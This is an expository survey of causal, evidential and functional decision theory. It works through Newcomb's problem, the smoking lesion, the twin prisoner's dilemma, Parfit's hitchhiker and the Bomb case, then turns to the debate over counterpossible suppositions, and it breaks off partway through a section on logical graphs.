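# Decision theories that do without counterfactual interventions, compared with causal, evidential and functional decision theory

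## How causal and evidential theories evaluate a choice that has been predicted or copied

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcomes of its acts. The main theories give the same advice for most everyday choices, such as whether to insure a house, but they differ on Newcomb-like problems, in which something outside the agent depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's choice. For example, a predictor may have filled a box yesterday based on what she expected the agent to do today, or a duplicate in another room may be working through the same choice by the same reasoning. The agent's act then carries information about things it does not cause, and a theory of choice has to specify how, if at all, that information should affect the choice.

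Two theories have dominated the debate since the late 1970s. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to bring about the best outcome, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. An agent following a more recent rival, functional decision theory (FDT), chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function. This means supposing that a mathematical function has a value it does not have. Several writers have looked for ways to choose well in Newcomb-like problems without that supposition, and their proposals either build on EDT and CDT or react against them.

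### Acts, states and expected utility

A decision problem consists of acts, states, utilities and probabilities. The acts are the options open to the agent. The states are the ways the rest of the world might be, exactly one of which obtains. Each pair of an act a and a state s gives an outcome, and the utility u(a, s) is a number that measures how much the agent values that outcome. Dollars will stand in for utility below. The probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by how probable the state is.

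The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. To evaluate an act, he has to weight its possible outcomes by the probabilities of the states *if* he performs it. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about how to interpret that "if".

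Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, sets the two formulas side by side. The evidential one uses ordinary conditional probability:

EDT(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of s and a together, divided by the probability of a. It has no value when the agent gives a probability zero, so an evidential agent cannot evaluate an act that she is certain she will not perform. The causal formula has the same shape and a different weight:

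CDT(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

The expression do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention, a supposition that sets the act to a and cuts it off from whatever normally determines it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write CDT this way in *Functional Decision Theory*. They also stress that both theories maximise expected utility and differ only in the hypothetical situation the agent constructs for each act.

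### Conditioning and intervening

Suppose Ana checks the forecast every morning and usually takes an umbrella when a weather front is coming. Three variables are enough to describe the case: whether a front is coming, whether Ana takes the umbrella, and whether it rains. In the causal graph, one arrow runs from the front to the umbrella, by way of the forecast, and another runs from the front to the rain. No arrow joins the umbrella and the rain.

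Suppose a front comes on 30% of days. Ana takes her umbrella on 90% of days with a front and 10% of days without one. It rains on 80% of days with a front and 10% of days without one. A neighbour who sees Ana leave with her umbrella conditions on that observation. He keeps both the arrow from the front to the umbrella and the arrow from the front to the rain. He reasons backward along the first to a 79% chance of a front, then forward along the second to a 66% chance of rain. Someone who instead intervenes, by making Ana take the umbrella whatever the forecast, deletes the arrow from the front to the umbrella. The chance of a front then stays at 30%, and the chance of rain stays at 31%.

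In symbols, with f for the presence or absence of a front:

P(rain | umbrella) = Σ_f P(f | umbrella) · P(rain | f)

P(rain | do(umbrella)) = Σ_f P(f) · P(rain | f)

The only difference is that the first line updates the probability of the front and the second does not. If there were an arrow from the act to the result, as there is from studying to passing, both operations would change the probability of the result, so the theories agree about ordinary decisions. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, they can disagree only when something correlates with the act and the act does not cause the correlation.

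### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right in 99% of similar cases prepared the opaque box and went away before the agent's choice. She put the $1,000,000 in it if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

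| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The evidential agent treats taking one box as evidence that the predictor foresaw that choice, so it assigns a full box a probability of 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

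The evidential agent takes one box. The causal agent draws the same kind of graph as for Ana's umbrella. Her disposition is a common cause of her act and the prediction, and intervening on the act does not change the prediction. Let p be her probability that the box is full, whatever its value.

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p, so the causal agent takes both. If she knows herself well, she will expect the predictor to have foreseen this and will set p at about 1%. She then values two-boxing at $11,000, as the evidential agent does. They disagree about one-boxing, the act she will reject, which she values at $10,000 and the evidential agent values at $990,000.

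Both calculations have strong intuitive support. Two-boxers argue that the money is already in the opaque box or it is not, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. (Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.) One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box is rich and nearly everyone who took two is not. Causal theorists usually concede this but deny that it matters, because they think the predictor has set out to reward irrational people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can even allow that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, while holding that the act of one-boxing remains irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards nobody for being irrational. She responds to the choice she expects, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect the million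 by predictably taking one box. That seems a fair answer to the complaint about rigged rewards, but it does not address the dominance argument.

The predictor's accuracy has little effect on what either theory recommends. A causal agent takes both boxes even against a perfect predictor. An evidential agent takes one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, because if the predictor is right with probability q whichever act the agent chooses, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever q is above 0.5005.

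### The smoking lesion

The wealth of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem may count in favor of EDT, but the philosopher Brian Skyrms supplied a case in which intuition goes against it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, which develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

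Suppose that 90% of smokers have the lesion and 10% of abstainers do. The chance of escaping cancer is about 11% given smoking and 89% given abstaining. The evidential value of smoking is therefore $109,000 and that of abstaining is $892,000, so on this simple reading the evidential agent abstains. The causal agent intervenes on her smoking, which leaves the probability of the lesion unchanged, and finds smoking better by $1,000.

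Most people side with the causal agent here. Abstaining does not affect the agent's arteries and only spares her some bad news. David Lewis, one of the founders of causal theory, objected in 1981 that noncausal theory commends an irrational policy of "managing the news" about things outside one's control. The best-known evidential reply is that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more about her lesion by giving in to it.

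The two problems have the same formal structure. In both, a background condition that the act cannot affect determines whether the agent gets the million, and the act determines whether she also gets a thousand. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published the first full statement of causal theory, concluded that a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke, or one-box and abstain. Anyone inclined to one-box and smoke needs to explain how the cases differ.

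Yudkowsky and Soares describe a test that does seem to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem. A causal agent is offered two binding commitments in advance, one to take a single box, before the predictor has studied her, and one to abstain from smoking, before any cancer has spread. She accepts the first because it causes a better prediction, and refuses the second because it causes nothing she wants. The problems differ because the predictor models how the agent decides, which a lesion doesn't do. A graph that shows only a common cause with two arrows omits this difference. A causal theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes, since by the time of the choice it is too late for a commitment to affect the prediction.

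### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The third standard case replaces the predictor with a copy. Two people who know they reason alike sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

If her twin is a perfect copy, an evidential agent treats her own cooperation as conclusive evidence that the twin cooperates, so she values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000. A causal agent assigns her twin's cooperation a probability q that stays the same whichever option she considers. Cooperating is then worth q × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more. She defects, her twin does the same, and each receives $1,000.

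These are the same figures as in the box problem, and Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed that this is no coincidence. He argued that Newcomb's problem is essentially an offer of a thousand dollars, together with a million that the agent receives only if some potentially predictive process indicates that the agent declines the thousand. The process need not come before the choice, and nobody need treat it as a prediction. Running a replica of the agent would do, whether the replica is a biological duplicate, a computer simulation or beads on an abacus. Another person in the same predicament is also a rough replica, which may be enough because the threshold is only 0.5005. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner serves as the predictor. Lewis added that dilemmas of this sort are common in real life, which weakens the excuse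 that such cases are too outlandish to need a view on.

Lewis would defect however alike the two prisoners were, for the same reason he would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. His choice does not affect his partner's, and defecting gets him a thousand more whatever his partner does. Others find this very hard to accept when the prisoners are exactly alike. Leslie (1991) imagines a double in another half of the universe who cannot fail to do as he does, so he can have a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and holds that it is as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done.

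### Three readings of "if"

Under both theories, an agent should consider what happens if she does each act, but "if" has more than one meaning in ordinary language. One example is the sentence "if Ana takes her umbrella, it rains", said of a day when no front is coming, Ana leaves her umbrella at home and it stays dry.

Read as a *material conditional*, the sentence means only that either Ana does not take her umbrella or it rains. The sentence is true because Ana does not take her umbrella. "If Ana takes her umbrella, her house burns down" is also true on this reading, for the same reason.

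Read as an *indicative conditional*, the sentence is something the neighbour might say at breakfast, before he knows what Ana will do. He has fair grounds for it, since most mornings when she takes an umbrella turn out wet. His confidence in it is naturally the conditional probability of a wet morning given that she takes an umbrella, which is 66%.

The *counterfactual* is "if Ana had taken her umbrella, it would have rained". That is false, because umbrellas do not bring rain.

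The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) repeats the usual textbook pair of conditionals, about the murder of President Kennedy. Someone who knows that Kennedy was shot will find it hard to deny "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but would have to believe in a conspiracy to accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have".

EDT weighs outcomes by the probabilities associated with indicative conditionals, while the earliest form of CDT uses the probabilities of counterfactuals. Robert Stalnaker suggested using counterfactuals in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) starts from the idea that a person facing a major decision rationally asks what would happen if he performed each act. The material conditional seems hopeless for this purpose because it is true whenever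 its antecedent is false. An agent that is sure it will not do something can therefore truly say that if it does, disaster follows. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes how the agent may then do what it was already sure it would do, because it fears a disaster that was never a real prospect.

Counterfactuals can be ambiguous. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about his eight hours of sleep, who can truthfully say that if he had got up at six he would have gone to bed at ten. He is reasoning backward from an act to what must have led to it. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, finds the same ambiguity in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. If you take both boxes and get $1,000, someone can tell you "if you had one-boxed, the prediction would have been different, and you would be rich", or "if you had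 one-boxed, the prediction would still have been the same, and you would have nothing". Either can sound true. Causal theorists need the second reading, so they stipulate that their counterfactuals hold fixed everything except the act and what it influences.

Even on that reading, the causal weights describe the agent's view only before she knows what she has done. Fusco shows in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that once an agent updates on having performed an act, her confidence in the counterfactual about it matches the evidential probability. This is because, after the act has happened, "if I were to do this, the box would be full" is true exactly when the box is full. A causal agent who learned that she had taken one box would be 99% confident of getting a million dollars.

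Some causal theorists do without counterfactuals. Lewis's 1981 formula averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts, and Skyrms's averages over the factors outside her influence. Another version uses *imaging*, which moves the probability of each world where the agent does something else to the nearest worlds where she performs the act. Conditioning on the act instead discards the worlds where she does something else and scales up the rest in proportion. In Newcomb's problem, imaging keeps the box's contents the same in the nearest worlds, and all these versions favour taking both boxes.

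The philosopher Brian Hedden has nevertheless argued that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory in the strict sense, and improves on it. In one of his examples, a person wants a window broken and sees that somebody else's rock is already on its way. If she throws her own rock, it will deflect the first and cause the window to break. But the window would have broken anyway, so throwing is wasted effort, and a rule of doing whatever causes good results wrongly favors it. In another example, a person wants to go for a walk. The walk does not *cause* itself, so a rule that counts only what an act causes misses its value. Gallow replies that the founders' formulas already handle both cases. The formulas concern what the agent can influence, and she can't influence whether the window breaks. They also assign value to the act and the state together, so they count the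 value of the walk itself. Gallow considers the dispute largely one over the name, and Hedden's theory and the standard causal one agree in the problems above.

### What an agent supposes about its copy

The twins discussed earlier can be treated as two runs of one deterministic program on identical inputs. The program returns either "cooperate" or "defect". The agent is still deliberating and does not know which, so she gives "cooperate" a probability q. When she intervenes on her act, she cuts the causal arrow from the program to her act but leaves the arrow from the program to her copy's act intact. She therefore supposes that the program returns whatever it in fact returns, that her copy acts accordingly, and that she performs the act under consideration whether or not the program returned it.

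In two of the four combinations that she then considers, the copies act differently. She is certain that neither will occur, but they still count in her calculation. The outcome in which she alone cooperates has weight 1 − q in the value of cooperating, and the outcome in which she alone defects has weight q in the value of defecting. These weights add up to 1 whatever q is. If she becomes sure that the program cooperates, she values defecting at $1,001,000, a sum that nobody in her position ever receives. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that when a perfect predictor replaces the copy, the causal agent imagines that the predictor fails at exactly this choice.

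Something in the supposed world must explain why the twins choose differently. Gallow points out in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that, if the laws of nature are deterministic, standard theories of counterfactuals imply that a different choice would have required either a violation of those laws or a different initial state of the universe. In the twins' case, either change can amount to a small, local fault in the agent's own machinery just before she acts, with no matching fault in the other room. This is not contradictory, since a machine can fail to carry out its program. Suppose that the program returns "defect". An agent who asks what cooperating would bring her is then imagining that the program still returns "defect" in both rooms, and that her copy obeys it but she does not.

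## Functional decision theory and the impossible suppositions it needs

When an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) considers cooperating, she instead supposes that the program she and her twin both run returns "cooperate". Her twin then cooperates too, and she gets $1,000,000. When she considers defecting, she supposes that the program returns "defect", so both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates, without ever supposing that the twins act differently.

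*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) describes FDT as the successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and a generalisation of the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It summarises FDT with the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

### The rule in two notations

Soares and Levinstein's formula has the same shape as those for EDT and CDT:

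FDT(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(fdt(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

The variable fdt(P, G) represents the output of the agent's decision function when it runs on her probabilities, P, and a graph of what depends on what, G. A causal agent intervenes on her act, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the output that determines the act. Anything else in the graph that depends on this output changes with it. If the agent has observed x, Yudkowsky and Soares write the variable as fdt(P, G, x), so which variable she sets depends on what she has observed.

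Kocurek writes the rule without a graph:

FDT(Δ, a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) · V(a, s)

Here Δ is the decision situation, V is the utility function, and δ is the function that scores each option x in that situation. "Argmax" picks out the option with the highest score. The double bar stands for imaging, which Kocurek equates, for simplicity, with the probability of a counterfactual. The weight on a state s is therefore the probability that s would obtain if the agent's function scored option a highest. CDT instead uses P(s ‖ a), the probability that s would obtain if the agent did a.

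Neither notation specifies where the weights come from. Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule with an operator that supposes a mathematical sentence to be true. They admit they do not know how to define this operator, so they instead require a graph that already shows what would change along with the function's output. They call constructing such graphs from observation perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

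### Subjunctive dependence

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. They may differ in design, and neither affects the other, but anyone who reads one display can be fairly sure what the other shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function.

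Functional decision theory treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if it had shown something else. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

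Subjunctive dependence does not require a common cause either. Humans and aliens might discover arithmetic independently and build calculators that agree. Timing also does not matter, so a prediction can depend subjunctively on a choice made years later.

### Newcomb's problem, step by step

The FDT agent draws a graph with a node for the output of her decision function. One arrow runs from this node to her act and another to the prediction, since an accurate predictor must have some model of how she decides. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box and the act together determine what she gets. The causal agent's graph is much the same, with her disposition as the common cause of her act and the prediction. But she intervenes on her act, while the FDT agent intervenes on the common cause.

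She then sets the output to "one box". Her act matches it, and so does the prediction in 99% of cases. Next she sets the output to "both boxes" and traces the same arrows. The expected values are the same as the evidential agent's, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so she takes one box.

An agent who knows that she reasons this way will be about 99% sure that the box is full, but she will still take only that box. When she considers taking both, she supposes that her function returns "both boxes" rather than holding the contents of the box fixed. On that supposition, the predictor has probably left the box empty.

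FDT and EDT recommend different actions in the smoking lesion problem. An FDT agent smokes, because no arrow runs from her decision function to her arteries and changing the function's output therefore does not change the probability that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares find the case surprisingly hard to state. In their version, the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and therefore which of two decision functions she runs, and she cannot tell which. If p is the probability that she has the lesion, smoking is better by p × $1,000. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

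### Policies and updateless choice

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without seeing what the predictor did, but FDT is more distinctive when she has already seen it. The philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case, in which a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to town if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the traveller, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

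Suppose she has reached town. A causal agent keeps the money, because paying no longer causes anything she wants. An evidential agent also keeps it, because she already knows she is safe and paying would indicate only that she will have less money. If they can foresee this in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there. An FDT agent evaluates what her decision function returns for the input "I am in town", and the driver's judgement depends on that output.

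Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

She pays, although she is standing safely in town.

Transparent Newcomb, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. The agent sees two full boxes. Causal and evidential agents take both, which is certain to gain them an extra $1,000. The FDT agent values leaving the $1,000 at about $990,010 and taking it at $11,000, assuming she would take both boxes if the million-dollar box were empty. To reach the second figure, she has to suppose that the million she is looking at was probably never there.

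Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares think the framing explains this, since the first story draws attention to a death in the desert and the second to a pile of unclaimed cash. They also argue that an agent who would gladly have committed in advance to leaving the $1,000 should be able to leave it without having made the commitment. An evidential agent would pay for a blindfold before approaching the boxes, which is odd for a rational agent.

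Agents who handle these cases well follow a good *policy*, a complete rule for which act to take after each possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy at once. The version above sets the output for one observation at a time, and they believe the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

Counterfactual mugging is a more demanding test. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails she asks the agent for $100. On heads she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the game will not happen again. Before the toss, if the predictor is reliable, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying only loses the agent $100.

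The traveller in town can argue that she would probably not be there if she were disposed to refuse to pay. The victim of the mugging can't argue this way, because the coin would have landed tails whatever her disposition. If she pays, it is because she still judges by the even odds she gave the coin beforehand. Such an agent is *updateless*, meaning that she follows the policy that looks best given her beliefs before the observation. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent is updateless, because her observations change which variable she sets but not her probabilities.

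### The Bomb case

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which this way of choosing looks much worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she predicted "right" and planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

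An FDT agent takes the left box. If her function returns "left", the simulation almost certainly returned "left" too, in which case there is no bomb and she saves $100. This policy carries so small a risk of burning to death that she would choose the right box only if her death were worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But she can see the bomb, and MacAskill objects to her choice using a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain which state she is in and what each act will bring should do what brings the most. Both CDT and EDT satisfy this principle here.

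Defenders reply that one should judge the policy by all the situations it governs, not only the one where it fails. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way about a fallible blackmailer. She has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts that 0.09% of the agents who would refuse will pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake this time. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and the agent would pay. By the same reasoning, of a trillion trillion agents who would take the left box, about one burns and the rest save $100 each.

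Some critics of FDT distinguish between a disposition it is good to have and an act it is rational to perform. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, agrees that an engineer might want to build agents who refuse blackmail. But he thinks a person already facing blackmail would be insane to accept ruin rather than make a small payment, because she can no longer avoid being blackmailed. The 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes the same distinction. Suppose everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those she predicts will cut off a leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. FDT recommends the amputation to someone who has already been awake for thirty years.

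A defender of FDT who accepts one-boxing with transparent boxes has already accepted the principle behind FDT's verdict in Bomb. Bomb shows how bad an outcome that principle can require an agent to choose, but it does not show that FDT is inconsistent. The argument that FDT agents end up richer cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether to count wealth across all the agents who share a policy or only from the moment of choice.

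Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents always do better across situations. He imagines someone who knows that having children would make her miserable, and who believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she values even a miserable existence. So she has children and is miserable, while a causal agent in her place has none and avoids the misery. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is superior only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They might exclude this case because her existence depends on her father's behaviour, but they admit that they have no formal definition of fairness.

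### Why the function could not have returned anything else

So far the FDT agent has supposed that her function returns first one output and then another, as though both were possible. Suppose a decision function calculates that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, and returns the name of the option with the larger value, "one box". To suppose that this same function returns "both boxes" on the same input is to suppose that 11,000 is larger than 990,000, or that one of the multiplications has a different answer. A machine running the function might malfunction and print the wrong word, but that would not change the function's output. The function is a fixed pairing of inputs with outputs, so a pairing with a different output here would be a different function.

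Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a *counterpossible*. The standard theory of counterfactuals evaluates a conditional at the nearest possible worlds where its first part is true. There is no possible world where 11,000 exceeds 990,000, so the theory counts every such conditional as true. "If my function returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be empty" is true, but so is "if my function returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be full", so an agent cannot use these conditionals to compare her options.

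The agent's uncertainty about her own function helps only a little. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures before knowing whether they are true, and an agent who is still deliberating is in a similar position. But she may already know that FDT agents take one box. She then has to evaluate an output that she is certain her function does not return, and ordinary conditional probability gives her no value for it.

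Yudkowsky and Soares find that the difficulty remains in a variant of FDT where the agent asks "what if I used a different decision function?", even though agents with other functions are possible. The predictor studied the agent's actual function, so if she imagines only that she now runs another one, the prediction stays the same. For the prediction to change too, she must imagine that predictors of her actual function forecast some other function's output, which is the supposition she wanted to avoid. Kocurek argues that the impossibility disappears if "my decision algorithm" means whichever algorithm the agent has in the imagined world, but Yudkowsky and Soares mean the particular function she actually computes.

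### Do causal agents also suppose impossible things?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT needs impossible suppositions too. In a deterministic world an agent can perform only one act, yet a CDT agent compares several. In Newcomb's problem she imagines a different act while holding fixed the behaviour of her decision function. They compare this to imagining that a well-functioning calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum stays at 7336. They argue that if an FDT agent cannot really control her function's output, then a deterministic CDT agent cannot control her act either.

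Vivek Hebbar (2026), in *Operationalizing FDT*, supports FDT's impossible suppositions with an example. A deterministic agent runs three times in identical circumstances, and each run can press a button. If at least two runs press it, she gets $1,000. If exactly one does, she loses $1. A causal agent who expects the other runs not to press leaves the button alone, because she imagines being the only one who presses it. That situation is impossible, since identical deterministic runs all make the same choice. Hebbar concedes that FDT also considers logically impossible situations but finds the one the causal agent imagines far less reasonable.

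*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rejects the comparison and quotes Schwarz's answer to it. Schwarz thinks that when we ask what would happen if the agent took one box, we imagine her decision function outputting one-boxing, not outputting two-boxing while her body does something else. He adds that Lewis's, Skyrms's and James Joyce's versions of CDT never appeal to impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options.

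The critics have the stronger argument here, though not by as much as they suggest. A causal agent often supposes things that she knows will not happen, and Hebbar's example shows that this can cost her money. But a broken calculator could show 3159 for 6288 + 1048, whereas nothing comparable could make the sum equal 3159. Even if the causal agent's suppositions were equally bad, that would not help an FDT agent work out what to expect under her own.

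### How probable anything is under an impossible supposition

An FDT agent needs the probability that the opaque box is full if her function returns "both boxes". Schwarz doubts that there is a sensible way to calculate it. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. Since everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, an agent who reasoned this way from a false supposition about her function would conclude both that the box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

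She might decline to draw those conclusions, but then her probabilities seem to violate the probability axioms. She must remain certain of elementary arithmetic to calculate anything, and arithmetic entails that her function returns "one box". The axioms require her to be certain of whatever her certainties entail, so she must be certain that her function returns "one box" while supposing that it returns "both boxes". This matters to Yudkowsky and Soares in particular because they want to adapt a theorem of Joyce's, which derives the maximisation of expected utility from constraints on preference and belief. According to Schwarz, that theorem assumes coherent probabilities under every supposition.

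Kocurek answers that the worry confuses the theorist's language with the agent's. One axiom implies that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. An agent who supposes "A and not A" seems to give both A and "not A" a probability of 1, which makes the total 2. But the theorist who states the axiom uses "not" in the classical sense, and the agent may not. Intuitionist logicians, for example, do not accept every sentence of the form "A or not A", so an intuitionist may give one of them a probability below 1. A theorist describing her beliefs can still say, in classical terms, that her probabilities for A and for its absence add up to 1. Kocurek proposes that an agent who supposes an impossibility is considering other interpretations of her words, on which the impossible sentence is true. Her probabilities over combinations of worlds and interpretations can then obey all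 the classical axioms.

This seems to answer the charge of incoherence, but it does not give the agent a probability that the box is full if the function returns "both boxes". Many coherent assignments are available, and the box is probably empty on some and probably full on others. Kocurek says that only some reinterpretations are reasonable, that context determines which, and that a complete theory would have to explain how. He also suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which dependencies to assume, though he would prefer an account of how an agent should assess them.

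A related problem is how much else changes under the supposition. Suppose FDT actually returns one act for Newcomb's problem and another for a different problem. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes a new output for Newcomb's problem may hold the other output fixed. If she may not, she could end up choosing an act in Newcomb's problem because of what a different act would bring about in the other problem.

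*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* extends the point to functions that are similar but not identical. A real predictor will rarely run an exact copy of the agent's decision function. Suppose the agent's function and the predictor's cruder model of her both return "one box". According to the essay, there is no fact of the matter about whether the cruder model also returns "both boxes" in the impossible world where the agent's function does, so FDT has no verdict even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor's simulation is exact.

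FDT becomes a kind of updateless EDT if the agent instead asks what she would expect if she *learned* that her function returned "both boxes". This is a question about ordinary evidence, so it usually has an answer. But if a gene makes people two-box, and the predictor looks only at the gene, then learning about her function gives the agent evidence about her gene, and she takes one box. FDT was supposed to ignore such correlations. Restricting the rule to correlations between algorithms does not help. In the essay's example, an algorithm detects a lesion and then both damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her function's output is evidence about that algorithm's output, so she abstains from smoking.

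### When two processes run the same algorithm

Even with a complete theory of impossible suppositions, an FDT agent would still need to know which parts of the world compute her function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't and omits it wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer and so runs a different algorithm. If the sign means the opposite there, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks that only the choice of interpretation decides between these descriptions. A predictor's simulation is also a physical process that someone has to interpret, so whether it runs the agent's algorithm, and therefore whether she should take one box, would depend on the same arbitrary choice.

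Looser standards create the opposite problem, because they can count too many processes as implementing the agent's decision function. Under most theories of physical computation, one process can implement many algorithms at once, provided that some mapping links its physical states to each algorithm's steps. MacAskill supposes that part of the American economy matches the agent's decision function under such a mapping. When the agent imagines her function giving a different output, she must then also imagine a different economy, and that difference could outweigh anything in the boxes.

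A defender might reply that she need not know whether the calculators are "really" the same. Anyone who knows the notation can work out one display from the other, and perhaps that is enough for dependence. It probably is for the calculators, but people can work out one thing from another in many ways, so this reply makes dependence harder to distinguish from correlation. MacAskill points out that a predictor might rely on the tendency of Scots to one-box and the English to two-box, or might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to tempt her. Neither predictor runs anything like the agent's algorithm, so on the natural reading FDT recommends two-boxing against both. Many people who favour one-boxing do so because the predictor is reliable, and do not care how the predictor does it.

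He adds that FDT's recommendations will change abruptly. Suppose a physical condition causes both one-boxing and a full box. FDT treats this as a lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose a person inspects the condition and fills the box accordingly. If she understands what she is doing, she looks like a predictor, and FDT recommends one box. A tiny difference somewhere between a mindless mechanism and a competent predictor must therefore reverse the recommendation. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT needs theories of algorithmic similarity and logical counterfactuals, and that neither is complete.

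### Cutting links and forgetting facts

Hebbar tries to fill some of these gaps by spelling out what it means to intervene on a logical fact. Hebbar starts with a graph of Parfit's hitchhiker in which "my algorithm pays" leads to "the driver saves me", which leads to "I am in town". In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so the agent cannot have observed it yet. In a logical graph, the agent can already have observed something downstream of what her algorithm does, as the traveller has when she knows that she is in town.

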